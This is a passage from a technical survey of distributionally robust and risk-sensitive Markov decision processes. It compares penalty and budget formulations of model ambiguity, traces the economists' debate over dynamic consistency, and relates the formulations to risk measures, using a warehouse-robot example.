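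With a large enough budget, a KL adversary can make an existing jam permanent, though it cannot make the working robot jam. Removing a next state with nominal probability $p$ takes a divergence of $\log(1/(1-p))$, which is 0.105 here. With at least that budget, the long-run average is 0 from the jammed state and 1 from the working state, so no constant gain exists. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can only reduce the chance of escape to about 0.0009 per step. A jam then lasts about 1,080 steps on average instead of 10, but the long-run average is still 1 from both states.

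*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a general condition. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. A constant-gain solution exists under a KL budget if

$$\rho<\log\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}$$

and the nominal MDP is weakly communicating. This means that some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. On the scale used here, the corresponding $\chi^2$ condition is $\rho<p_{\min}$. Under $s$-rectangularity, with the paper's larger shared budget, the limits are smaller by a factor equal to the number of actions, because the adversary can spend everything on one of them.

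In the jammed-robot example, the KL limit is exact. The $\chi^2$ limit of 0.1 is slightly stricter than necessary, because making the jam permanent requires a divergence of 0.111. In other models, both limits can be far too strict. If any transition has a probability of one in a million, the KL budget must be below about one in a million, even if removing that transition would leave every state reachable.

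For TV, any positive budget is enough, and the nominal MDP need not be weakly communicating. The adversary can send the process from any state to any other, so no starting state is permanently safe. With a TV budget of 0.05, the working robot jams with probability 0.05 and the jammed robot escapes with probability 0.05, so the average is 0.5 from both states. This result requires that the adversary can add transitions that $P_0$ rules out. Under the narrower definition of TV that Yang's group uses, a budget of 0.1 makes the jam permanent but cannot make the working robot jam, and the averages are again 0 and 1.

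Under the paper's conditions, some stationary policy is optimal. It can be deterministic under $(s,a)$-rectangularity but may have to randomise under $s$-rectangularity.

The paper covers only budgets, but the same example shows that a penalty needs a condition too. Keeping the robot jammed forever adds a KL penalty of $0.105\lambda$ per step, so the penalised average from the jammed state is $0.105\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below about 9.5, this is less than the working robot's average of 1, and no constant gain exists. Discounting keeps the difference between any two states' values finite, so a KL penalty never removes a transition. Without discounting, the loss from a jam grows without limit as the jam continues, and the adversary can drive the chance of escape to zero.

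## Whether the two formulations are equivalent over many steps

Over many steps, a designer can usually find a penalty weight and a budget for which the two formulations give the same optimal value from one chosen starting state. With the same weight and budget, the formulations will generally give different values for other states and different worst-case kernels, and sometimes different policies. They match exactly only if a parameter varies from state to state or a single budget covers the whole future.

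### A theorem about one number

The result that later papers cite for the equivalence comes from Yang and colleagues. Fix the MDP, the divergence and a distribution $\mu$ of starting states. Let $V^*_\rho$ and $V^*_\lambda$ be the optimal robust values, and write $V(\mu)=\sum_s\mu(s)V(s)$. The theorem has two halves:

- for every $\rho>0$ there is a $\lambda>0$ with $V^*_\lambda(\mu)=V^*_\rho(\mu)$;
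- for every $\lambda>0$ there is a $\rho>0$ with the same equality.

The proof uses the intermediate value theorem. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, $V^*_\lambda(\mu)$ rises from a minimum towards the optimal value of the ordinary MDP. As $\rho$ grows from zero, $V^*_\rho(\mu)$ falls from that optimal value to the same minimum. If both functions are continuous, then for each $\lambda$ there is a $\rho$ that gives the same value, and vice versa.

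The curves rise and fall for the same reasons as in a single step. The proof that they don't jump uses two of the theorem's assumptions, that there are finitely many states and that $P_0$ gives every next state a positive probability. No kernel's divergence can then exceed some finite number $D_{\max}$, which under $\chi^2$ is $1/p_{\min}-1$ for a smallest probability $p_{\min}$. Raising $\lambda$ by $\varepsilon$ therefore raises the total for any kernel by at most $\varepsilon\gamma D_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the optimal value can't move by more than that. For the budget, the contraction property gives

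$$\|V^*_\rho-V^*_{\rho'}\|_\infty\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}\big|C^{s,a}_\rho(V^*_\rho)-C^{s,a}_{\rho'}(V^*_\rho)\big|.$$

The one-step value on the right is continuous in the budget, so the long-run value is too.

The curves also share their end points. When $\lambda$ is very large, the adversary's divergence must be close to zero, as in a single step, and a theorem by Imre Csiszár then implies that its kernel approaches $P_0$. An adversary with no penalty or a very large budget always sends the process to the worst next state, so both floors solve $V(s)=\max_a\{r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s')\}$.

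The assumption of positive probabilities is only mildly restrictive. If some transitions are impossible and the adversary is not allowed to add them, the same argument works with the smallest positive probability. Assuming that $f$ is differentiable is more restrictive because it excludes TV, whose $f$ has a kink at 1.

The second half of the theorem is false for TV. Take the two-state chain from the previous section, where the process stays in the rewarding state with probability 0.9 and $\gamma=0.9$. Its nominal value is 5.263. The penalised TV value is $1+0.81\lambda$ until $\lambda$ reaches 5.263, and 5.263 from then on. With $\lambda=6$ the adversary leaves the nominal model unchanged, whereas any positive budget $\rho$ up to 0.9 lowers the value to $1/(0.19+0.9\rho)$. The two values therefore match only at $\rho=0$, but the theorem states that they match at some positive $\rho$. The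 same failure occurs in any MDP once $\lambda$ reaches the gap between the highest and lowest state values. A differentiable $f$ prevents it, because an adversary that can lower the value at all then always changes the transition probabilities at least slightly.

The first half of the theorem also has an exception, which differentiability does not remove. In the chain under $\chi^2$, a budget of 9 lets the adversary end the process after one reward, so the value is 1. The penalised value is $1+8.1\lambda$ for small $\lambda$ and is above 1 for every positive $\lambda$. Budgets of 9 or more therefore match only $\lambda=0$, and the theorem should allow $\lambda=0$ for them.

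For moderate parameters, the chain behaves as the theorem says. Under $\chi^2$, $\lambda=5$ gives a value of 4.777. A budget of about 0.0205 gives the same kernel as $\lambda=5$ but a value of only 4.373. A budget of about 0.0051 gives the same value as $\lambda=5$ but a different kernel, with a persistence probability of 0.879 instead of 0.857. The second budget is exactly a quarter of the first, as in a single step under $\chi^2$, because the adversary can do harm in only one of the two states. These pairs depend on the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, the budget that gives the same value as $\lambda=5$ rises to 0.0114.

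The theorem establishes only that $V^*_\lambda(\mu) = V^*_\rho(\mu)$. It doesn't cover the policy or the kernel, and a different starting distribution $\mu$ may need a different pair of $\lambda$ and $\rho$. Tang and colleagues cite it as showing that the robust value functions of the two forms are equivalent for a suitable penalty, which is a stronger claim because a value function has an entry for every state.

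### A penalty weight corresponds to different budgets in different states

Under a fixed penalty weight, the adversary uses more divergence where the next-state values vary more. With $\chi^2$ and $\lambda=5$, it uses 0.09 at the platform edge, where these values have standard deviation $\sigma=3$. Suppose the warehouse also has a narrow doorway, and going through it is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 9 otherwise, when the robot scrapes the frame. Then $\sigma=0.3$, and the adversary uses only 0.0009.

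Suppose the robot is equally likely to start at the platform or at the doorway, and leave out discounting. The theorem then pairs $\lambda=5$ with a budget of about 0.0190:

| Start | Value at $\lambda=5$ | Value at $\rho=0.0190$ |
|---|---|---|
| Platform edge | 8.550 | 8.587 |
| Doorway | 9.896 | 9.859 |
| Average | 9.223 | 9.223 |

The averages agree, but both of the separate values differ. A robot that always started at the platform would need a budget of 0.0225 to match $\lambda=5$, and one that always started at the doorway would need a hundredth of that, 0.000225.

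The mismatch can also change the policy. For example, the robot could have a safe alternative in each place: the ramp worth 8.5 at the platform, and a wide door worth 9.87 beside the narrow one.

| Setting | At the platform | At the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty $\lambda=4$ | ramp | narrow door |
| Budget $\rho=0.02$ | edge | wide door |

The first policy takes the ramp and the narrow door. It is not optimal under any single budget $\rho$, because the ramp is best only for $\rho$ above 0.028 and the narrow door only for $\rho$ below 0.01. Similarly, no single penalty weight $\lambda$ gives the second policy, which takes the edge and the wide door, since the edge is best only for $\lambda$ above 4.5 and the wide door only for $\lambda$ below 0.75.

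In a single step, every choice that is optimal under a budget is also optimal under some penalty weight $\lambda$, but this is not guaranteed over many steps. The single-step argument still applies to each state separately, but it may require a different $\lambda$ in each. The converse, that every choice optimal under a penalty is also optimal under some budget, fails in a single step with three actions, and over many steps it fails with only two actions per state. The two formulations can still produce similar policies in practice, as Tang's experiments found for well-chosen parameters.

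### Letting the parameter vary

The two forms agree exactly if the designer may set a separate budget $\rho(s,a)$ for each state and action. Solve the penalised problem first, and choose each budget so that the one-step values match:

$$C^{s,a}_{\rho(s,a)}(V^*_\lambda)=R^{s,a}_\lambda(V^*_\lambda)\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

For KL, $\chi^2$ and TV, every state-action pair has a budget $\rho(s,a)$ at which the constrained and penalised backups of $V^*_\lambda$ are equal. The constrained Bellman operator with these budgets therefore leaves $V^*_\lambda$ unchanged. Since the operator has only one fixed point, $V^*_\lambda$ is also the optimal constrained value in every state. Each action also has the same score in both problems, so their optimal policies are the same. Under $\chi^2$, as long as no reweighted probability would be negative, the budgets are $\rho(s,a)=\sigma(s,a)^2/(16\lambda^2)$,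 where $\sigma(s,a)$ is the standard deviation of $V^*_\lambda$ at the next state. A fixed $\rho$ can likewise be converted to weights $\lambda(s,a)$, which may be zero where the budget reaches the floor.

These budgets match the values but not the kernels. Setting each budget to the divergence that the penalised adversary uses does not always match the kernels either, because removing the penalties changes the values on which earlier choices depend. Suppose the robot starts at a junction and nominally goes with equal probability to the platform edge or to a quiet aisle worth 8.3 for certain. With $\lambda=5$, the edge is worth 8.55, so the adversary at the junction makes the aisle more likely. Replacing the penalty at the platform with a budget of 0.09, the divergence used there, lowers the edge's value to 8.1, so the adversary at the junction makes the edge more likely instead.

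A correction to the rewards repairs this. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the divergence of the penalised worst-case kernel, and give the constrained problem the reward

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\lambda\,\rho(s,a).$$

The added term equals the discounted penalty at that pair. Both problems now have the same values, optimal policies and worst-case kernel. In the example, the value of the edge is again $8.1+5\times0.09=8.55$.

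This saves no computation, because the designer has to know $V^*_\lambda$ before setting the budgets, and changing the rewards changes every budget.

### One budget for the whole future

A lifetime budget restores the link between a single budget and a single weight. Instead of limiting each step, it limits the expected discounted sum of divergences:

$$V^\pi_B(\mu)=\inf_P\Big\{\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tr(s_t,a_t)\Big]\ :\ \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}D_f\big(P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le B\Big\}.$$

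The penalised objective is the return plus $\lambda$ times this same sum. Attaching a multiplier $\lambda$ to the lifetime constraint therefore produces the penalised problem, and the formula from the single step carries over to the whole task:

$$V^\pi_B(\mu)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{V^\pi_\lambda(\mu)-\lambda B\big\}.$$

This step requires the adversary's problem to be convex. The return is a complicated function of the kernel, but the problem becomes convex when written in terms of $x(s,a,s')$, the expected discounted number of times that the process makes each transition. For a fixed policy, the possible $x$ form a convex set, the return is linear in $x$, and the total divergence is convex in $x$. For KL in continuous time, Hansen and colleagues instead treat discounting as a random stopping time. This turns the discounted sum into an ordinary relative entropy, which is convex.

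Maximising over policies as well only adds a second maximum, and two maxima can change places:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_B(\mu)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{V^*_\lambda(\mu)-\lambda B\big\}.$$

A policy that is optimal for the lifetime budget is therefore optimal for a single penalty weight $\lambda$ applied at every state and action. A designer can find this policy by solving ordinary penalised problems for different values of $\lambda$ and keeping the solution with the best score. In the chain, $\lambda=5$ corresponds to a lifetime budget of 0.0808 under $\chi^2$, and the constrained value is $4.777-5\times0.0808=4.373$.

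One weight is enough because the adversary can move divergence from one state to another. It moves divergence to where an extra unit does more harm, until the marginal harm is the same everywhere, and that common rate is $\lambda$. With equal chances of starting at the platform edge and at the narrow door, and no safe alternatives, $\lambda=5$ corresponds to a lifetime budget of 0.04545. The adversary uses 0.09 in one place and 0.0009 in the other, and lowers the expected return by 0.455 on average. An adversary limited to 0.04545 in each place lowers it by only 0.352.

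The converse still fails in general, because the three-action counterexample has only one step, and over one step a lifetime budget is the same as a per-step budget. The converse does hold in Hansen's economic model when the order of moves doesn't matter, because the adversary in that model distorts random shocks, and the divergence of those distortions doesn't depend on the decision maker's plan. In an MDP, the divergence does depend on the policy, because it is counted only at the states and actions that the policy visits.

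### Why the remaining budget becomes a state variable

Under a per-step budget, the adversary's options in a state don't depend on the past. Under a lifetime budget they do, because divergence used at one step is not available later. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Time Inconsistency of Robust Control?*, write the discrete-time KL problem recursively by adding the remaining budget $b$ to the state. In the notation used here, for a fixed policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$, the recursion is

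$$V_b(s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P,\,b'\ge0}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V_{b'(s')}(s')$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\gamma\Big[D_f(P\,\|\,P_0)+\sum_{s'}P(s')\,b'(s')\Big]\le b.$$

At each step, the adversary now distorts the next-state probabilities and chooses how much budget $b'(s')$ to leave for each possible next state. The constraint applies to an average, so the adversary can leave a lot for one outcome by leaving little for the others. In the chain, it starts with a budget of 0.0808. It has 0.0808 again if the process stays in the rewarding state, and nothing if the process leaves. The budget never shrinks in the rewarding state because the adversary leaves none for the state where it could do no harm.

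When the adversary allocates the budget optimally, an extra unit of budget lowers the planner's value by the same amount now as in every possible next state. This amount is the multiplier $\lambda$, which therefore stays constant along every path. Given $\lambda$, the remaining budget equals the expected discounted divergence still to come, which depends only on the current state, so a planner who works with $\lambda$ does not need to include the remaining budget in the state.

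### The dispute over changing one's mind

Economists disagreed about whether a sensible decision maker could hold preferences based on a lifetime bound on model error. The difficulty arises when the decision maker reconsiders a plan halfway through.

Suppose the robot intends to use the ramp, worth 8.5, but finds it blocked with probability 0.1. It then has to choose between the platform edge, with its usual one-in-ten chance of a slip, and calling for help, which is worth 3. Leave out discounting, and give the adversary a lifetime KL budget of 0.11. At the start, the plan to take the edge if necessary has a worst-case value of 7.88, against 7.04 for the plan to call for help. The robot plans to take the edge, and then finds the ramp blocked. What it does next depends on which kernels it now considers:

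| What limits the adversary once the ramp is blocked | Edge | Help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original set of kernels, updated by Bayes' rule | 0 | 3 | help |
| The budget that the adversary left for this event, 0.72 | 4.14 | 3 | edge |
| The matching penalty weight, $\lambda\approx3.93$ | 6.95 | 3 | edge |

In the first row, the robot abandons its plan even though the plan already provided for everything it has since learned. The original set contains kernels under which the ramp is almost never blocked. Such a kernel can make a slip certain after a blockage and stay within the budget, because an event that follows such an unlikely blockage adds almost nothing to the expected divergence. Once the ramp is blocked, the low probability of a blockage no longer matters, but the slip is still certain under that kernel.

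*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) shows exactly when a decision maker who evaluates plans by their worst case will not later reverse them. The set of distributions over whole futures must be rectangular, meaning that any permitted distribution for the next step can be combined with any permitted distributions for what follows. The decision maker must also update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. Separate limits on divergence at each state and action produce a rectangular set, but a single limit on relative entropy over the whole future does not.

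Their remedy is to enlarge the set until it is rectangular. They collect the one-step distributions that the original set allows in each situation and permit every combination of them. In the example, the enlarged set contains a kernel that blocks the ramp with probability 0.27 and then makes a slip certain. Under this set, the edge plan is worth 6.24 at the start, less than the 7.04 for calling for help. The robot therefore plans to call for help and later does so, which makes the plan consistent. However, the adversary can now choose a kernel with more than six times the permitted divergence.

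Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency can have a drawback. In their example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. People tend to prefer a bet on "blue or green", which has a known chance of two in three, to a bet on "red or green". If they will first learn whether the ball is green, enlarging the set of probabilities to make it rectangular reverses this ranking. With the paper's range of probabilities, the worst-case chance becomes 0.44 for "blue or green" and 0.5 for "red or green". Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is "problematic" in some settings but natural in most economic models.

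Hansen and Sargent wrote their 2001 reply after seeing an early version of this criticism. They point out that the penalised form is consistent by construction, since it satisfies a Bellman equation with a constant $\lambda$. For the lifetime budget, they recommend the approach in the second row of the table, where the decision maker inherits the remaining budget and doesn't revisit the probabilities of events that have already happened. They "see very little appeal" in letting an adversary distort those probabilities.

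Epstein and Schneider object that the inherited budget depends on things that did not happen. In their example, two savers reach the same situation with equal wealth and face identical prices from then on, but they make different choices because prices would have differed in an event that neither experienced. The same is true of the robot. If the ramp had been worth 6 instead of 8.5, the adversary would have left a budget of 1.16 for a blockage instead of 0.72. The edge would then be worth 2.61 and the robot would call for help, even though the ramp is blocked in both cases and the options ahead are identical.

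Hansen and Sargent's defence also depends on the assumption that it makes no difference whether the decision maker or the adversary moves first. That assumption fails in this variant because the robot can choose only between two fixed plans. With the ramp worth 6, the robot still plans at the start to take the edge, by 5.68 to 5.20, but it later abandons that plan even though it inherits the remaining budget. The penalised formulation doesn't need this assumption. With the matching weight of about 3.09, the penalised robot values the edge at 6.18 and carries out its plan.

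Hansen and Sargent concede that their state variable is forward-looking and depends on unrealised alternatives, so preferences may seem "too endogenous". They compare it with models of habit, in which past consumption shapes present tastes and reflects earlier expectations. They acknowledge that the comparison is partial, because a remaining budget, unlike a habit, cannot be calculated from past consumption alone. They also ask why anyone would commit to a fixed schedule of per-step budgets, which the rectangular approach takes as given.

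Hansen and colleagues gave the longer reply in a 2006 article with Gauhar Turmuhambetova and Noah Williams. In a 2004 draft, they call the rectangular enlargement "immense" and argue that it removes nearly all the content of an entropy limit. Under KL, ruling out the blocked ramp requires a divergence of only 0.105, and ruling out a very rare event requires almost none. The original limit therefore places no restriction on the adversary after a sufficiently unlikely event. This argument is strong for KL budgets on the whole future, but it does not count against modest per-step budgets specified from the beginning.

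The draft also constructs a rectangular set. It calculates the divergence that the penalised adversary uses at each date and in each situation, and uses these amounts as per-step limits. The derivation first includes a penalty on those limits in the objective, then drops it. This is harmless if the limits depend only on the date, since the total penalty is then a constant. If they depend on what has happened, the adversary's choices affect which limits apply later, so dropping the penalty can change the worst-case kernel, as it did at the junction with the quiet aisle. Hansen and Sargent warned in 2001 that per-step limits recovered from the lifetime solution would typically not lead to identical decisions.

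## What each formulation guarantees, and its reading as an attitude to risk

Once a designer has settled on a policy, the practical question is how badly it could do if the model is wrong. Write $V^\pi_P(s)$ for the expected return of a fixed policy $\pi$ when the true kernel is $P$. The constrained value is the minimum of these returns over the ambiguity set, so

$$V^\pi_P(s)\ \ge\ V^\pi_\rho(s)\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal P_\rho.$$

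For a kernel outside the set, the constrained value alone gives no bound. The penalised value is the minimum, over all kernels, of the return plus $\lambda$ times the discounted divergence. It therefore can't exceed that sum for any particular $P$, and moving the penalty to the other side gives

$$V^\pi_P(s)\ \ge\ V^\pi_\lambda(s)-\lambda\,\Delta^\pi_P(s),\qquad \Delta^\pi_P(s)=\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}D_f\big(P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

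Both guarantees follow directly from the definitions Yang and colleagues use. They also hold if the kernel changes over time, for instance as the warehouse floor wears smooth. Both concern the average over many runs, so a robot with a high robust value can still fall in any single run.

### The two guarantees at the platform edge

For the edge under $\chi^2$, $\lambda=5$ and $\rho=0.09$ give the same worst-case kernel. Their guarantees compare as follows:

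| True slip probability | Divergence | Expected return | Bound from $\lambda=5$ | Bound from $\rho=0.09$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 9.00 | 8.55 | 8.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.028 | 8.50 | 8.41 | 8.10 |
| 0.19 | 0.090 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.444 | 7.00 | 6.33 | none |
| 0.50 | 1.778 | 5.00 | −0.34 | none |

The penalised bound is at least as good in every row. In a single step, this always holds when the two parameters are matched by kernel, because the two bounds are equal at the limit of the budget and the penalised one rises as the divergence shrinks. When the parameters are matched by value, the budget gives the better guarantee. For example, a budget of 0.0225 guarantees 8.55 for any slip probability up to 0.145, where the penalised bound is only 8.44.

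The penalised bound weakens quickly, though without a sudden drop. At a slip probability of 0.5 it is below zero, which makes it no use to the designer, who already knew that the return couldn't be negative.

Over many steps, the guarantees also differ in how they treat rare errors. Suppose the robot reaches the platform in one run out of a thousand and always slips there, and the model is right everywhere else. The divergence at the platform is 9, so the true kernel lies outside any budget below 9 and the constrained guarantee no longer applies. The penalised guarantee with $\lambda=5$ weakens by only $5\times9/1000=0.045$, because $\Delta^\pi_P$ weights each divergence by how often the policy encounters it.

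Zhang and colleagues tested policies beyond the budget assumed in training. Their environment is a circle of 14 states with high-, medium- and low-risk zones, where a move sometimes lands one step off target. They computed each policy's worst return within KL budgets of increasing size. The penalised policies were generally about as robust as a policy optimised for a budget, and sometimes more robust when the test budget was much larger than the assumed one. Policies trained with a smaller $\lambda$ tended to do worse at small test budgets and better at large ones. These results fit the gradual guarantee, but they are weak evidence that penalties themselves help, because the environment is tiny and a policy trained with a larger budget might have done equally well.

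### A bound outside the budget

A designer who solves the constrained problem through its dual gets more than the value. The solution includes a multiplier $\lambda(s,a)$ at each state–action pair, and for any $P$ the one-step dual gives

$$C^{s,a}_\rho(V)\ \le\ \mathbb E_P[V]+\lambda(s,a)\big(D_f(P\,\|\,P_0)-\rho\big).$$

Applying this at every step with $V=V^\pi_\rho$, and writing $D_t$ for the divergence at step $t$, yields

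$$V^\pi_P(s)\ \ge\ V^\pi_\rho(s)-\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\lambda(s_t,a_t)\,(D_t-\rho)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

This bound holds for every kernel and weakens gradually. It improves when the model is accurate at some pairs and leaves part of their budget unused. At the edge with $\rho=0.09$, the multiplier is 5 and the bound is identical to the penalised column of the table. The budget's sharp cut-off therefore comes from reporting only a single number, as people usually do, and keeping the multipliers avoids it.

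### Bounding the constrained value from penalised ones

A designer who has solved only penalised problems can still bound the constrained value. If $P$ respects the budget at every step, then $\Delta^\pi_P$ is at most $\rho(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$. Inserting this in the penalised guarantee and choosing the best weight gives

$$V^\pi_\rho(s)\ \ge\ \sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{V^\pi_\lambda(s)-\frac{\lambda\gamma\rho}{1-\gamma}\Big\}.$$

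The right-hand side equals the value under a lifetime budget of $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is loose to the extent that an adversary gains by using less divergence in some states and more in others.

In the two-state chain with $\gamma=0.9$ and a $\chi^2$ budget of 0.0205, the constrained value is 4.373. The penalised formulation gives its highest lower bound on this value, $4.53-0.55=3.98$, at a penalty weight of about 3. The bound is loose because the adversary can do no harm after the process leaves the rewarding state, but the bound lets it use the budget for those later steps earlier. At $\gamma=0.99$ the adversary can shift far more of the budget this way, and the bound falls to 2.73 while the true value is 6.60. The bound is tight only when an extra unit of divergence does the same harm at every state-action pair the process visits. For long horizons it is better to evaluate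 the policy under the budget directly.

### A penalised value is not a return

As the edge and chain examples showed, a penalised value includes a penalty that the robot never receives, so on its own it isn't a lower bound on the return.

Reporting the return and the divergence separately solves this problem. If $P^*$ is the worst-case kernel, the return under $P^*$ is $V^\pi_\lambda-\lambda\Delta^\pi_{P^*}$, and no kernel with the same or a smaller lifetime divergence gives a lower return. For the chain, the return under $P^*$ is 4.373 and the lifetime divergence is 0.0808.

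### The same values without an adversary

So far the robot has allowed for errors in its model and judged policies only by their average return. It would get the same numbers if it treated the model as exact and were averse to risk.

A convex risk measure $\sigma$ assigns each uncertain prospect a number, higher for worse prospects, and obeys three rules. Improving every outcome never raises the risk. Adding a sure amount $m$ lowers it by exactly $m$. The risk of a blend of two prospects, outcome by outcome, is never more than the same blend of their risks. A duality theorem by Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied shows that every such measure has the form

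$$-\sigma(V)=\inf_P\big\{\mathbb E_P[V]+D(P)\big\}$$

for some penalty function $D$. Taking $D=\lambda D_f$ gives $R_\lambda(V)$, and the zero-or-infinite penalty that stands for a hard budget gives $C_\rho(V)$.

Zhang and colleagues carry this over to many steps. They define the risk-sensitive value of a policy as the solution of

$$\widetilde V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)-\gamma\,\sigma_{s,a}(\widetilde V^\pi)\big],$$

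where $\sigma_{s,a}$ measures risk under the nominal distribution $P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)$. Their Theorem 2 states that if $\sigma$ and $D$ are dual in this sense, the risk-sensitive and penalised robust problems have the same value for every stationary policy, the same optimal value and the same score for every action. Substituting the dual form turns one Bellman equation into the other, and each has only one solution. The group's learning algorithm for the KL penalty relies on this equivalence.

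### Random policies

For a random policy, Andrzej Ruszczyński's older Markov risk measure mixes the next-state distributions of all the actions and then measures the risk of the mixture, whereas Zhang's version measures the risk of each action and then averages the results.

Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the ramp, worth 8.5 for certain, and calling for help, worth 3 for certain. Under Zhang's definition the policy is worth 5.75, since neither action carries risk. Under the Markov risk measure with a $\chi^2$ penalty and $\lambda=5$, it is worth 5.37, because the coin toss adds variance. The Markov version lets an adversary tamper with the coin, and here the adversary lowers the chance of the ramp from 0.5 to 0.36. There is little reason to guard against this if the robot generates its random numbers reliably.

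For f-divergences, the two definitions give the same optimal value. An f-divergence is jointly convex in $P$ and $P_0$, so the value of a mixture under the Markov measure is never above the average of the values of its parts. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal under both definitions, and the definitions agree for deterministic policies. Zhang and colleagues warn that the optimal values can differ for other risk measures, such as mean semi-deviation, and when the objective also rewards random actions, as it does in the many algorithms that use an entropy bonus.

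The guarantee also depends on whether the adversary sees the action before moving. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) assumes that it does. In the paper's example, the decision maker picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, the adversary sets the odds of an outcome $z$ that is 0 or 1, and the reward is $(a-z)^2$. If the adversary sees $a$ first, the best guaranteed expected reward is 1/4. If it knows only the distribution of $a$, the decision maker can guarantee 1/2 by choosing 0 or 1 with a fair coin toss. The $(s,a)$-rectangular model assumes the adversary sees the action, so randomising never helps in it.

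### Which divergence gives which risk measure

The one-step formulas translate into attitudes to risk as follows:

| Divergence | Penalty $\lambda$ | Budget $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| KL | entropic risk, $-\lambda\log\mathbb E_0[e^{-V/\lambda}]$ | entropic value at risk at level $e^{-\rho}$ |
| $\chi^2$ | mean minus variance$/(4\lambda)$ | mean minus $\sqrt\rho$ standard deviations |
| TV | mean after capping values at $V_{\min}+\lambda$ | $(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}+\rho V_{\min}$ |

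The entropic value at risk is the best bound obtainable from entropic risks of different strengths, and the dual of a KL budget of $\rho$ has exactly this form, at level $e^{-\rho}$. Any kernel that multiplies no probability by more than $e^\rho$ fits within that budget, so the constrained value is never above the CVaR at the same level. It can be well below, as at the edge with $\rho=0.1$, where the CVaR is 8.90 and the constrained value is 7.43.

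The $\chi^2$ row holds only while no reweighted probability would be negative. Otherwise, the plain mean–variance rule can rank a worse prospect above a better one. With $\lambda=2$, it gave the rare prize in the earlier example a negative score, ranking it below a certain payoff of zero. The robust value avoids this because a minimum over probability distributions can't fall below the lowest outcome.

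Doubling every outcome doubles the robust value under a budget, but not under a smooth penalty such as KL or $\chi^2$. A convex risk measure that scales in this way is called coherent. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) proves that applying a coherent risk measure at every step is equivalent to solving a robust MDP with a hard ambiguity set. The paper's ambiguity sets contain only distributions that give zero probability wherever $P_0$ does, so the result doesn't cover a TV adversary that can add new transitions.

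### Risk at each step and risk of the total

The table describes risk in the next state's value, which generally differs from risk in the total return. In the chain, the total return has mean 5.263 and variance 7.45. Applying a mean–variance rule to this return with $\lambda=5$ gives 4.89, while the penalised value is 4.78.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose the robot crosses the platform edge twice, for a total of 20, 10 or 0, and the adversary may multiply any transition probability by up to ten. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) shows that such a cap is equivalent to applying CVaR afresh at each step. The adversary can make both slips certain, which reduces the value to 0 and multiplies the nominal probability of two slips, 0.01, by a hundred. Under the nominal model, the worst tenth of the totals averages 9. Imposing the cap at every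 step is therefore too conservative for a designer who wants protection against the worst tenth of runs.

Bäuerle and Glauner identify a case in which the robust problem is also a coherent risk measure of the total. The state must lie on a single scale, the noise must always push in the same harmful direction, and the ambiguity set must have a single most extreme reweighting. The same distorted noise distribution is then the worst case everywhere, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary MDP. The CVaR cap satisfies the last condition, but KL and $\chi^2$ budgets don't, because their worst reweighting depends on how the values are spread.

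The KL penalty is special because, without discounting, taking the entropic risk at each step gives the entropic risk of the total return $X$. Osogami uses this to prove that, over a finite number of steps, a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising the expected exponential utility $-e^{-X/\lambda}$. The paper's printed formula sets the risk-aversion parameter equal to the weight on the divergence, but by the paper's own definition it is the reciprocal of that weight. A reader who copies the printed formula would weaken the adversary when trying to be more cautious. A companion theorem covers random rewards with uncertain distributions, where the designer first replaces each reward with its own entropic risk.

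Discounting breaks the equivalence. Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether exponential utility of a discounted return still has a robust interpretation. It does for a deterministic policy, but with a different penalty. The entropic risk of the whole discounted return is a minimum over distributions of entire trajectories, and the KL divergence between two such distributions is the undiscounted sum of the expected divergences at each step. Exponential utility therefore corresponds to an undiscounted KL penalty. This penalty becomes heavier over time relative to the discounted rewards, so the worst-case kernel and the best policy depend on the time step.

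The comparison also yields a guarantee for single runs. The discounted penalty is the more cautious of the two, so $V^\pi_\lambda$ is at most the entropic risk value of the discounted return $X$. Markov's inequality then gives, for a deterministic policy in the nominal environment,

$$\Pr\big(X\le V^\pi_\lambda-\lambda c\big)\le e^{-c}\qquad\text{for every }c\ge0.$$

At the edge with $\lambda=5$, the value is 7.53. A slip yields $1.51\lambda$ less than this, so the bound guarantees that its probability is at most 0.22, compared with a true probability of 0.1.

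### What the axioms separate

Decision theorists ask which patterns of choice would reveal that someone uses one of these criteria. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterise everyone who ranks options by

$$\min_P\big\{\mathbb E_P[u]+c(P)\big\},$$

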